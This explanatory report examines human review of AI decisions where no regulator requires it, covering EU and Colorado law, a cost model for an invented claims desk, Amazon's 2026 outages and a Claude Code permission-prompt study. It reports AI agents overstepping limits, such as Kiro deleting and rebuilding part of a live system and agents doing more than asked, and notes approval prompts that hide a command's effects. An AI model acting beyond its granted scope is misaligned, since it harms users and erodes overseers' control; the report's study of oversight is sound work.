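# Human review of AI decisions when no regulator requires it

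## What human review of AI decisions is, and when nobody outside requires it

Human review of an AI decision means that a person checks what an AI system has decided or recommended, before or after it takes effect. For example, an adjuster reads the file of an insurance claim that a model has recommended refusing, a recruiter looks again at applicants whom a screening tool ranked low, or a programmer approves a command before a coding agent runs it. Organisations cite such checks as a reason to trust their systems, and in some fields the law requires them. Often, though, no authority requires the review, or none finds out whether it happens. The organisation then has to decide for itself how much review to pay for and find out whether the review works.

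Review is one part of human oversight, a wider term that people have used loosely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

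Because oversight in this sense must be "deliberate", it needs people whom the organisation has appointed and trained for it. An employee who happens to notice a strange output does not count. The work is also usually shared. An operator may look at single outputs while an expert takes the borderline cases and developers study how the system behaves over months. Sharing the work can leave gaps in responsibility. When the group tried out its framework on a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of two official overseers would take responsibility.

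Monitoring and intervening depend on each other, because a reviewer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. A reviewer does not oversee the system if they can spot a bad refusal but not reverse it, or if they can reverse any decision but see only a score and an "approve" button.

Gaube and colleagues consider human oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. It can do this at three levels of ambition. People can take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence, they can detect and correct its errors, or they can rely on it selectively enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone. Reviewing individual decisions mostly means detecting errors. A firm can have a reviewer sign every file and still fail this test if the reviews don't reduce harm. Gaube and colleagues also warn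 that overseers who are merely present can create an illusion of control and can become scapegoats for failures that began with the designers or the organisation.

### Three layers of oversight

The same framework divides oversight into at least three layers. For example, a hospital might use AI to look for bleeding in head scans. In the real-time layer, a radiologist sees that the AI's report on one patient is wrong and corrects it before anyone acts on it. In the systemic layer, a developer sees from many patients' results that the model's accuracy is drifting and retrains the model. In the compliance layer, a compliance officer sees from patients' reports that the hospital is falling short of its obligations and orders the retraining.

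Reviewers at each layer need to tell the others what they find. A radiologist who keeps seeing the model miss the same kind of bleed can correct the error for each patient, but the fault stays in the model until somebody tells the people who can change it.

The compliance layer changes most when there is no regulator. Gaube and colleagues give it the task of enforcing regulatory and contractual obligations. Without regulation, only contracts and the organisation's own rules remain, and the organisation must find someone inside to enforce those rules.

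### Four forms of review

Reviews also differ in their timing. With approval before action, nothing takes effect until a person agrees. For example, the claim stays open until the adjuster confirms the AI's proposal. This form can stop any error that the reviewer notices, but it delays every decision.

With intervention during operation, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can halt or correct it. This suits processes that unfold over time, such as automated insulin delivery or an AI agent working through a long task. It protects only against problems that become visible in time for the person to act.

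In review of exceptions, the system decides ordinary cases and a person reviews unusual ones, such as those involving large sums, low confidence scores or complaints. This saves a great deal of labour, but how well it catches errors depends on the rule that selects the cases. If the system makes an error with high confidence in a small, routine case, no reviewer sees it unless someone complains.

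Sampling afterwards means checking a selection of decisions that have already taken effect. It comes too late to prevent harm in those cases, although the firm can still reverse some of the decisions. A random sample shows how often decisions go wrong overall, which complaints or flagged cases cannot show. In a sampling audit, a second person independently checks a sample of decisions that an earlier reviewer approved, which tests the reviewer as well as the AI.

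### Terms for how review fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. It can affect experts as well as beginners, even on the first file of the morning.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many similar requests in a row, such as permission prompts. A related weakness is better documented. As Gaube and colleagues note, people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and productivity targets that reward fast acceptance make the problem worse.

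An override occurs when a reviewer changes or rejects the AI's decision or recommendation. The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers override. The rate is popular because firms can calculate it from their logs, but it is hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that the AI is nearly always right or that reviewers approve decisions without reading them, and a high rate may include many cases where reviewers replaced a correct decision with a wrong one.

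The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that reviewers detect. It comes much closer to what a firm wants to know, but it is harder to measure because the firm has to learn about the errors its reviewers missed. A wrong decision that passes review and takes effect is called an escaped error.

### Three situations without enforcement

An organisation can face no outside enforcement because no rule covers its decisions, a rule covers them but does not apply yet, or a rule applies but nobody checks compliance. As of early December 2026, European Union and Colorado law contain all three situations.

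The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. These are stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products like medical devices and toys. In insurance, the listed uses include risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not claims settlement.

Colorado's statute has different gaps. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers "consequential decisions" in employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It does not cover content moderation, advertising, fraud prevention or low-stakes routine decisions. Insurers covered by a separate Colorado statute on algorithms and unfair discrimination automatically count as compliant in their insurance business, and many health-care organisations are exempt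 except as employers. The bill replaced a broader 2024 law that had never taken effect. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a critical account by a privacy advocacy group, lists what the new bill dropped, including the duties to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments.

Elsewhere, a rule exists but does not yet apply. The AI Act's oversight duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force and moved them to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. Legislators delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were both behind schedule. The law firm Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk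 systems intended for public authorities.

The wait could be longer for some systems. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date, it may keep supplying the same type and model without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design. A firm that buys an older product and does not modify it may therefore not be subject to the new duties until well after December 2027.

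Colorado's act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A person who suffers an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or materially worse terms, may then ask for "meaningful human review", which the firm must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, must be trained for the task, and must consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer must also know enough about the system to understand its intended use, its limits and the main factors behind its output, and must not default to that output. A firm that owes nobody a review can still use these requirements as a checklist. The attorney general has to add detailed rules before the act takes effect, and the law firm Seyfarth reads the proposed rules as turning review into a staffed, documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible.

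The Colorado right is still narrow. Review begins only when the person who lost out requests it, so wrong refusals that nobody contests go uncorrected, as do mistakes in the customer's favour.

Enforcement also looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and it gives individuals no new right to sue. A firm that receives a notice of violation has sixty days to fix the problem if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, although knowing or repeated violators may not get that time. For fiscal year 2026–27, the Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The act applies for only six months of that year, and later budgets may be larger.

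Early signals from the enforcer also suggest that a firm with a perfunctory review will not be the first target. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the attorney general's department as planning to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw fairly objects that such a statement binds nobody and gives businesses nothing firm to plan on.

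Elon Musk's company xAI added to the uncertainty when it challenged the 2024 law in court in April 2026, and a federal court ordered the attorney general to hold off enforcement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the order also covers the replacement law and lasts until fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold in early October.

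California offers a less obvious case of a rule that may go unchecked. Its regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, and they apply only where a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A business whose reviewers meet this test is exempt from the rules, so it has a reason to claim that they do, and the business itself initially judges whether they do.

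Some existing laws already limit automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Colorado's existing privacy rules let consumers opt out of profiling in decisions about matters such as loans, housing and insurance. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a company may refuse the opt-out if the processing was "human involved" but must honour it if the processing was only "human reviewed", so a light check is not enough to justify refusal. Sector rules can go further. SB 1120, a 2024 California statute, lets only licensed clinicians deny care as medically unnecessary. Ordinary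 liability also still applies. Under Colorado's new act, using an automated system is no defence to a claim under discrimination or consumer protection law.

### An invented claims desk

Suppose a firm's AI makes 1,000 claim decisions a day. No law requires the firm to have a person review any of them, and nobody outside the firm will ask whether a person did.

The AI gets 2% of the decisions wrong by refusing a claim the firm owes, paying one it does not owe, or getting the amount wrong. A reviewer cannot tell whether a decision is right without working through the file. If it is wrong, the reviewer needs five minutes on average to find the error, though some errors show in the first minute and others take much longer.

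An error takes ten minutes to repair once the reviewer has caught it. An uncaught error takes up the equivalent of 600 minutes of work, which covers the complaint, the reopened file, the letters and any money the firm cannot recover. Because everything is measured in minutes, the firm can compare the time it spends on checking with the time it saves by preventing errors.

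## Why organisations underinvest in review, and how to make the case for it

The drawbacks of review are immediate and much easier to see than its benefits. At the claims desk, reviewers' salaries would appear on the claims manager's budget, and each decision would take longer to go out. When a reviewer stops a wrong refusal, no complaint arrives and nobody reopens the file. A missed error may take months to surface, and then the complaints team deals with it, or the claimant gives up and absorbs the loss, so a claims manager who cuts review may never learn what it was preventing.

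Who loses also depends on the type of error. The firm loses money when the AI pays a claim the firm doesn't owe, but keeps money it owes when the AI wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant doesn't contest it. A manager who looks only at the firm's accounts therefore has a reason to check payments and not refusals.

Time records can make the problem worse. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, revisits an experiment in which consultants used OpenAI's GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants who had the model and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, against 37.7 minutes for those without it, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, against 84.5%. A firm that measured only time would record a saving of 30%. Lijo calculates that the model was worth using on this task only if finding and undoing a wrong answer took less than about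 47 minutes of a consultant's time. Current models are far better than GPT-4, but a firm that measures only time will still misjudge any task that its model handles badly.

### Targets for speed and AI use

Promises about AI often rest on how fast a model produces its output. In 2025 OpenAI announced that frontier models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. The experts took 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing an output took 109 minutes. As Lijo points out, a firm that reviews every output can therefore go at most 3.7 times as fast, even if the AI works instantly and never makes a mistake. To exceed that limit, the firm must make review faster or skip it. A manager who has promised anything near a hundredfold speedup has no time left for review.

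Employees often check AI's work without being given time for it. *Botsitting*, a blog post by rawveg, describes the Work AI Index, a survey of 6,000 office workers that the AI vendor Glean published with university researchers in June 2026. The workers estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours a week giving it context, supervising it and fixing its mistakes. The Work AI Index calls this labour "unbudgeted". Only part of the 6.4 hours is checking. Still, if a firm counts prompts and finished tasks but not checking, an employee who checks carefully looks slower than one who doesn't.

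Staff responsible for AI ethics met similar obstacles before today's AI agents existed. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Most said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as press attention, and that the work was neglected because nobody was sure whose job it was. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that such staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and to justify work that company metrics did not capture. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on, and raising a concern could put their careers at risk. Both studies cover ethics work in general, so they are only indirect evidence about the review of individual decisions.

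*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a more recent survey, by the research firm Vanson Bourne, of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. Some 45% believed their people used AI output without checking it, and 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. These are managers' beliefs about their own teams, and nobody observed the work.

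Indifference is an unlikely explanation, judging by the same survey. Governance and responsible use were among the highest priorities for 45% of respondents, compared with only 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible. Security, governance and compliance was also the most common area of heavy AI investment, at 47%. But a company can spend heavily on access controls and compliance software without paying anyone to review the AI's decisions.

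### The reviewer as a shield

A nominal reviewer can be useful to a firm even if they catch nothing. Once a named person has approved a decision, the firm can tell an angry customer or a journalist that a human was responsible. If someone at the claims desk approves each file after five seconds, the review takes 83 minutes a day and, on the model described below, catches about one error every three days, but every file still has a person's signature.

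Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of overseeing AI agents now falls almost entirely on users. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to audit outputs and double-check for mistakes, but users lack most of the tools they would need to do so. This is a position paper based on earlier research, not a new experiment. If they are right, many firms are making people responsible for oversight that they have little chance of carrying out.

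### How much checking pays

Lijo offers a simple model of how long a reviewer should spend on each decision. Suppose a decision is wrong and a reviewer starts reading the file. The model assumes that every further minute gives the same chance of exposing the error, as long as the reviewer hasn't found it yet. If finding an error takes κ (kappa) minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

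1 − exp(−V/κ)

At the claims desk, where κ is 5, reviewers find 18% of the errors in one minute of checking, 63% in five and 86% in ten, so they find far fewer in the second five minutes than in the first.

The mathematics comes from search theory. Bernard Koopman set out this detection formula in a 1946 report for the US Navy and published a method for distributing limited search effort in 1957. Lijo credits Koopman and applies his results to checking AI output.

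The next step is to put a value on a catch. Let c be the cost of an escaped error and R the cost of repairing one that the reviewer has caught. Each catch then saves c − R, which is 600 − 10 = 590 minutes at the claims desk. If the AI's error rate is q, checking at first saves q(c − R)/κ minutes for every minute spent. With q at 2%, that is 0.02 × 590 ÷ 5, or 2.36 minutes. Checking is worth starting only if this number is above 1, which means that q must be above:

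κ/(c − R)

The break-even error rate for the claims desk is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The AI is wrong more often than that, so the desk should check its decisions.

The return falls as the reviewer reads on, because fewer undiscovered errors remain. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking saves only one minute. This happens after κ × ln(q ÷ break-even rate) minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the claims desk, this is 5 × ln(2.36), or about 4.3 minutes per decision.

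At that pace, reviewers catch about 11.5 of the 20 daily errors and miss about 8.5. The table shows the time this takes in minutes a day.

| | No review | 4.3 minutes per decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checking | 0 | 4,293 |
| Repairing caught errors | 0 | 115 |
| Escaped errors | 12,000 | 5,085 |
| Total | 12,000 | 9,493 |

The review takes about 72 hours of reading a day, or nine people working eight hours each, and saves about 42 hours more than that. The nine salaries are easy to find in the accounts, but the larger saving comes from avoided complaints, which the accounts don't show.

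In this model, a firm that checks optimally lets errors through at the break-even rate, however accurate the AI is, until the AI becomes good enough to leave unchecked. For the claims AI, that rate is about 8.5 wrong decisions a day. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, reviewers should spend 8.9 minutes per decision, and about 8.5 errors would still escape each day. A better AI therefore saves checking time without making the results more accurate. Making errors easier to find helps with both time and accuracy. If reviewers needed an average of 2.5 minutes to find an error instead of five, only about 4.2 errors would escape each day, and the net saving would more than double to about 5,400 minutes.

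In the model, too much trust in the AI can also look like efficiency. Suppose the claims manager believes the AI is wrong 1% of the time, when the true rate is 2%. Reviewers would spend about 50 seconds on each file. The firm would save about 3,550 minutes of staff time a day, and the manager could report a large gain in productivity. But escaped errors would double to about 17 a day, and the total loss from review time and errors would rise by the equivalent of about 1,530 minutes. Overestimating the error rate at 4% would raise it by only about 970. A manager who is unsure of the rate should therefore lean towards checking more.

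Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs that another AI model had drafted. In 30% of the briefs, one figure was wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40 briefs. When it had the true rate, none got through. The theoretical model predicts that effort rises gradually with the error rate, but in another part of the test the reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing. The test supports the general claim that misplaced trust reduces checking. It involved no people, so it can't confirm that 4.3 minutes is right for a human reviewer.

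### When someone else pays for the errors

So far the claims desk has borne both the work of review and the full loss from errors. Now suppose that the firm bears only 40% of the loss from an escaped error, or 240 minutes. The other 360 minutes fall on claimants, who spend time contesting the decision or lose money they should have received.

The firm's break-even error rate rises to 5 ÷ (240 − 10), or about 2.2%. The AI's error rate of 2% is now below it, so the firm's best choice is not to review, even though the AI's accuracy and the damage its mistakes do haven't changed.

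| Minutes a day | No review | 4.3 minutes per decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost to the firm | 4,800 | 6,442 |
| Cost to others | 7,200 | 3,051 |
| Total | 12,000 | 9,493 |

The review that is best overall would take about 1,640 more minutes of the firm's time each day than no review, but would save everyone else about 4,150 minutes.

At this error rate, the firm gains from checking only if it bears more than 260 of the 600 minutes, or about 43%. Just above that share, only a small amount of checking is worthwhile. A firm that bears half of the 600 minutes would do best to spend about 45 seconds on each file, which catches fewer than three of the 20 daily errors. It could still truthfully say that a person reviews every decision. The firm's interest in saving its own time is enough to explain such superficial review, without any bad faith or laziness.

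The same thing can happen between departments. Suppose the firm bears all 600 minutes, but only 240 fall on the claims department's budget and the rest on the budgets of complaints, legal and finance. The review would benefit the firm but leave the manager who has to pay for it worse off.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model uses an average loss per error, and rare disasters can make estimates of that average badly wrong. Suppose one escaped error in a thousand causes a loss of 600,000 minutes instead of 600, perhaps through a major lawsuit. The average loss then doubles, and the break-even error rate falls by half to about 0.42%. But with 20 errors a day and no review, such a case occurs about once every 50 working days. About two months in three would contain no such case, and a manager who relied on records from one of those months would estimate the average loss at half its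 true value. Averages are also a poor guide to losses that could bankrupt the firm, because a bankrupt firm can't use savings from ordinary days to make up the loss.

A firm also has duties to the people it makes decisions about, such as honouring a valid claim even when checking it isn't worth the time. In the model, each wrongful refusal counts as 600 minutes, which can be traded off against reviewers' salaries. A firm that rejects that trade-off can first set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals, then use the model only to find the cheapest way to stay within it.

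The model also assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision into a wrong one, that every repair works, that each wrong decision contains only one error that counts, and that reviewers search as well on the last file of the day as on the first. Real reviewers get tired, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight needs. Fatigue would raise κ, so reviewers would catch fewer errors in the same 4.3 minutes than the table shows.

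### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail business shows how a company may respond when it bears much of the cost itself. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the company's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week. The longest, on 5 March, lasted six hours and prevented customers from checking out or seeing prices. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, summarising a Business Insider article based on internal documents, put the losses at 120,000 orders in an incident on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. According to those documents, Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to the first incident. The second followed a change released without the formal documentation and approval process.

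The role of AI is in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that a briefing note for an engineering meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Roytburg reports that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of the document, and that the reference to generative AI had disappeared before the meeting.

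Amazon published a rebuttal saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial assertions, but did not specify which. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, which draws management lessons from the outages, nevertheless presents the additional senior reviews as fact.

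Amazon seems to have tightened its checks on code more generally. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, under which two people must review an engineer's work before any change. This would be consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule applies to every change to those systems, with or without AI. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, which reproduces part of the Business Insider article, says some failures occurred because basic safeguards, such as requiring two people to authorise a change, were "either lacking or bypassed".

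Even by Amazon's own account, the AI's bad advice affected the website through a person who acted on it. Amazon attributed the damage to a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. It had also blamed a person for an earlier disruption, in December 2025, when its coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of a live system in its cloud business. After that disruption, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses the company of cutting staff, pushing AI tools and then blaming people for failing to supervise them. Quinn, a consultant on cloud costs, gives no evidence that the job cuts caused the outages, but is right to criticise where Amazon put the blame, because an engineer who has only the AI's summary of an old wiki page cannot easily tell that it is wrong.

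Amazon didn't need a regulator to order the reset, because it could count the lost orders within days and bore the loss itself. A claims desk has no comparable count of the people who accept a wrongful refusal.

### Arguments that can persuade managers

The best way to make the case is to start with a number the manager can judge from experience. At a 2% error rate, the claims desk gains from review once an escaped error takes up more than 260 minutes (four hours and twenty minutes) of its time. A manager who doubts the 600-minute estimate may still agree that a wrongly decided claim takes up more than 260 minutes of the firm's time. Someone can check this by following ten or twenty escaped errors through every department and adding up the time and money. This also shows costs that never reach the claims manager's budget.

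If most of the cost of errors falls on other departments, a better estimate of that cost won't change the claims manager's incentives. Senior management can charge the claims department for the errors it lets through, or pay for the review from a central budget. It should do this before the firm books its savings from AI, because review time left out of the original business case and added a year later looks like an overrun.

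Managers under pressure to move quickly may be more open to review than they seem. In the survey that Pogorelec describes, 87% of respondents wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. Someone making the case for review can offer these managers a clear test for when it can stop. By Lijo's calculation, a firm with a break-even error rate of 0.85% needs 352 carefully checked decisions in a row without an error before it can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is lower than that. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time would pass less than once in a thousand attempts. The test gives managers a realistic way to end the expense, and the firm doesn't have to rely on anyone's impression that the AI is fine.

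Good timing also helps make the case for review. Rakova and colleagues found that organisations tended to act under outside pressure, and Amazon added checks after its website failed. Someone who wants a review budget should have a costed proposal ready before the next incident, because senior managers will be looking for something to approve afterwards.

These arguments fail if the firm really bears only 40% of the cost, because review then loses it money. Contracts or insurance may shift more of the cost back to the firm. If they don't, the proposal should say that review would add about 27 hours a day to the firm's work and save claimants and others about 69. Senior management or the board should decide whether to spend the firm's money that way, and to decide properly they need to see the effects on others as well as on the firm.

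## Choosing which decisions a person reviews, and at what point

The claims desk's figure of 4.3 minutes per decision is based on every file getting the same treatment, but few firms need to work that way. A firm can spend ten minutes reviewing the refusal of a claim for a burnt kitchen and none reviewing a payment for a cracked phone screen. It can also choose whether a person reviews a decision before it takes effect, afterwards, or only when something seems wrong.

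### Sorting the decisions

A single AI system usually makes several kinds of decision, so the firm should begin by listing them. A claims AI pays small claims and large ones, refuses others and marks some as possible fraud. A coding agent reads files, changes them, deletes data and sends messages. For each kind of decision, the firm then works through five questions:

1. Should an AI make this decision at all?
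2. Could a reviewer see an error in the information they would have?
3. How much harm would an error do, and could anyone undo it?
4. How long can the decision wait?
5. How many such decisions are there, and do the reviewers have enough hours for them?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) offers a test that firms can borrow for whether an AI should make a decision. The answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far the organisation can trust the algorithm for that task. If the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unproven. In mixed cases, Green would leave the decision with people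 unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

A reviewer can only catch an error that shows in the material they have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run. Checking the finished product may not help either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it delivers.

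Claims files have similar gaps. If the AI refuses a claim because the claimant forgot to attach a receipt, a reviewer won't find the receipt in the file, and the firm would do better to ask for it before refusing. Review is also a weak check on judgement calls with more than one defensible answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomised trial in which a coin flip decided which option an analyst's AI agent was told to favour. The analysts went along with that option 86% of the time.

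A firm can judge severity consistently by writing a scale with examples. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a report on the company's coding agent, uses a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Actions of the same type can differ in how easily they can be undone. Deleting a file is a nuisance if there is a backup, but it may be a disaster if that was the only copy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, therefore recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. A firm also has to consider whether it would discover a mistake in time to correct it, which it may not if a claimant accepts a wrong refusal.

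The time available rules out some kinds of review. An insurance claim can wait a day for an adjuster, but a bank that has to accept or block a card payment within a second has no time for a person to review it first. The bank must set automatic limits beforehand and check samples afterwards.

A firm should consider the volume of decisions last, because otherwise it tends to determine every other choice about review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. When reviewers have too little time, a firm should take whole kinds of decision out of individual review, starting with the least harmful, and record that it has done so. Speeding up every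 review instead would take time away from dangerous decisions as well as harmless ones.

### Six arrangements

The answers should point to one of these arrangements, or to a combination.

| Arrangement | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Few decisions, severe errors, enough time | Attention falls with repetition |
| A person approves a plan | Long tasks with many small steps | The agent may depart from the plan |
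| A person reviews exceptions | Many routine decisions and some recognisably risky ones | Errors that look routine get through |
| A person samples afterwards | Many cheap, reversible decisions | Most errors have already taken effect |
| An automated check escalates to a person | Fast decisions with dangers the firm can describe | Nobody sees what the check misses |
| A person decides without the AI | Decisions that need a lot of judgement, or an unproven AI | It is slow, and people make mistakes too |

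Approving a plan gives the reviewer more information than approving single commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show one raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format, while plans and side-by-side views of file changes are the most informative. But the agent may not stick to a good plan. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents do more than asked without breaking any permission rule, so plan approval works best with automatic limits on what the agent can touch.

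A firm that reviews exceptions can pick them in more than one way. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated ways of choosing cases to review in SNAP, the US programme that helps poorer households buy food. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves. They want to catch mistakes before the money goes out, but don't have enough staff to check every case in full.

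One option is a statistical risk score, which ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error but doesn't show the reviewer where to look. The other is an AI tool that reads the file and flags a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. In the simulation, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with flags.

Some of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that reviewers would spend ten minutes searching one part of a case, with a 50% chance of correcting any errors there, but only five minutes checking a flag, with an 80% chance of correcting a real error. The result held when these figures varied widely, but nobody has yet shown that an AI tool can flag SNAP errors this well. Such a tool also can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, though a risk score may still send a reviewer to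 that case.

### The claims desk in four tiers

Suppose the claims desk's 1,000 daily decisions fall into four kinds. An error still causes an average loss of 600 minutes to claimants and the firm combined, and reviewers still need an average of five minutes to find one.

| Kind of decision | Decisions a day | AI errors a day | Minutes lost per error | Arrangement | Files a person opens | Staff minutes |
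|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Small payments | 700 | 7 | 100 | Sample one in 20 afterwards, 10 minutes each | 35 | 350 |
| Refusals | 200 | 8 | 800 | Approve each one first, 9 minutes | 200 | 1,800 |
| Large payments | 80 | 4 | 900 | Approve each one first, 11 minutes | 80 | 880 |
| Suspected fraud | 20 | 1 | 1,300 | A person decides, 30 minutes | 20 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | | | 335 | 3,630 |

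The times for refusals and large payments come from Lijo's formula. For small payments, the break-even error rate is 5 ÷ (100 − 10), or 5.6%. The AI is wrong only 1% of the time, so checking every small payment would waste time. Reviewers check a sample to see whether that 1% is rising.

People now open 335 files a day instead of 1,000, and review takes about 60 hours instead of 72. If the person deciding fraud cases is wrong as often as the AI would have been, about 9.8 errors a day take effect, compared with 8.5 when every file got 4.3 minutes of review. The firm is still better off, because seven of the 9.8 are minor mistakes in small payments. The combined burden of staff time, repairs and errors, measured in minutes, falls from 9,493 to about 7,190. A manager who tracked only the number of errors that took effect would conclude that the sorting had made things worse.

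By the model's estimate, the firm would save about 1,500 minutes a day if the AI recommended an outcome for the 20 decisions in the fraud tier and a person reviewed each file for 13 minutes. The case for keeping these decisions with people is that deciding whether a customer lied takes a lot of judgement, and a reviewer who starts from the AI's finding of fraud may never form an independent view.

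Sorting decisions also strengthens the business case for review. In the earlier example, a firm that bore only 40% of the loss from errors did best with no review. Here, reviewing refusals pays for itself if the firm bears more than about 17% of the loss from a wrong refusal, because the AI makes more mistakes on refusals and each mistake costs more.

An automated check could improve even the cheapest tier. If a tool flagged errors in small payments as well as Chohlas-Wood assumes, it would raise about seven flags a day. Checking them would take 35 minutes and save about 400. All these results depend on knowing the error rate for each kind of decision, so a firm should carefully check a random sample of each before setting the tiers.

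### The Claude Code experiment

Having a person approve every action is the most familiar arrangement, and an experiment with Claude Code shows how badly it can work. Claude Code used to ask users before it ran most commands. Anthropic wanted to compare their answers with the decisions of auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks each action.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a study. The testers knew that it involved coding and that they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

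The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Putting these testers behind the classifier as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would explain the testers' decline, but shorter sessions alone would not have made their review a good check, because they missed about five out of six dangerous commands even near the start.

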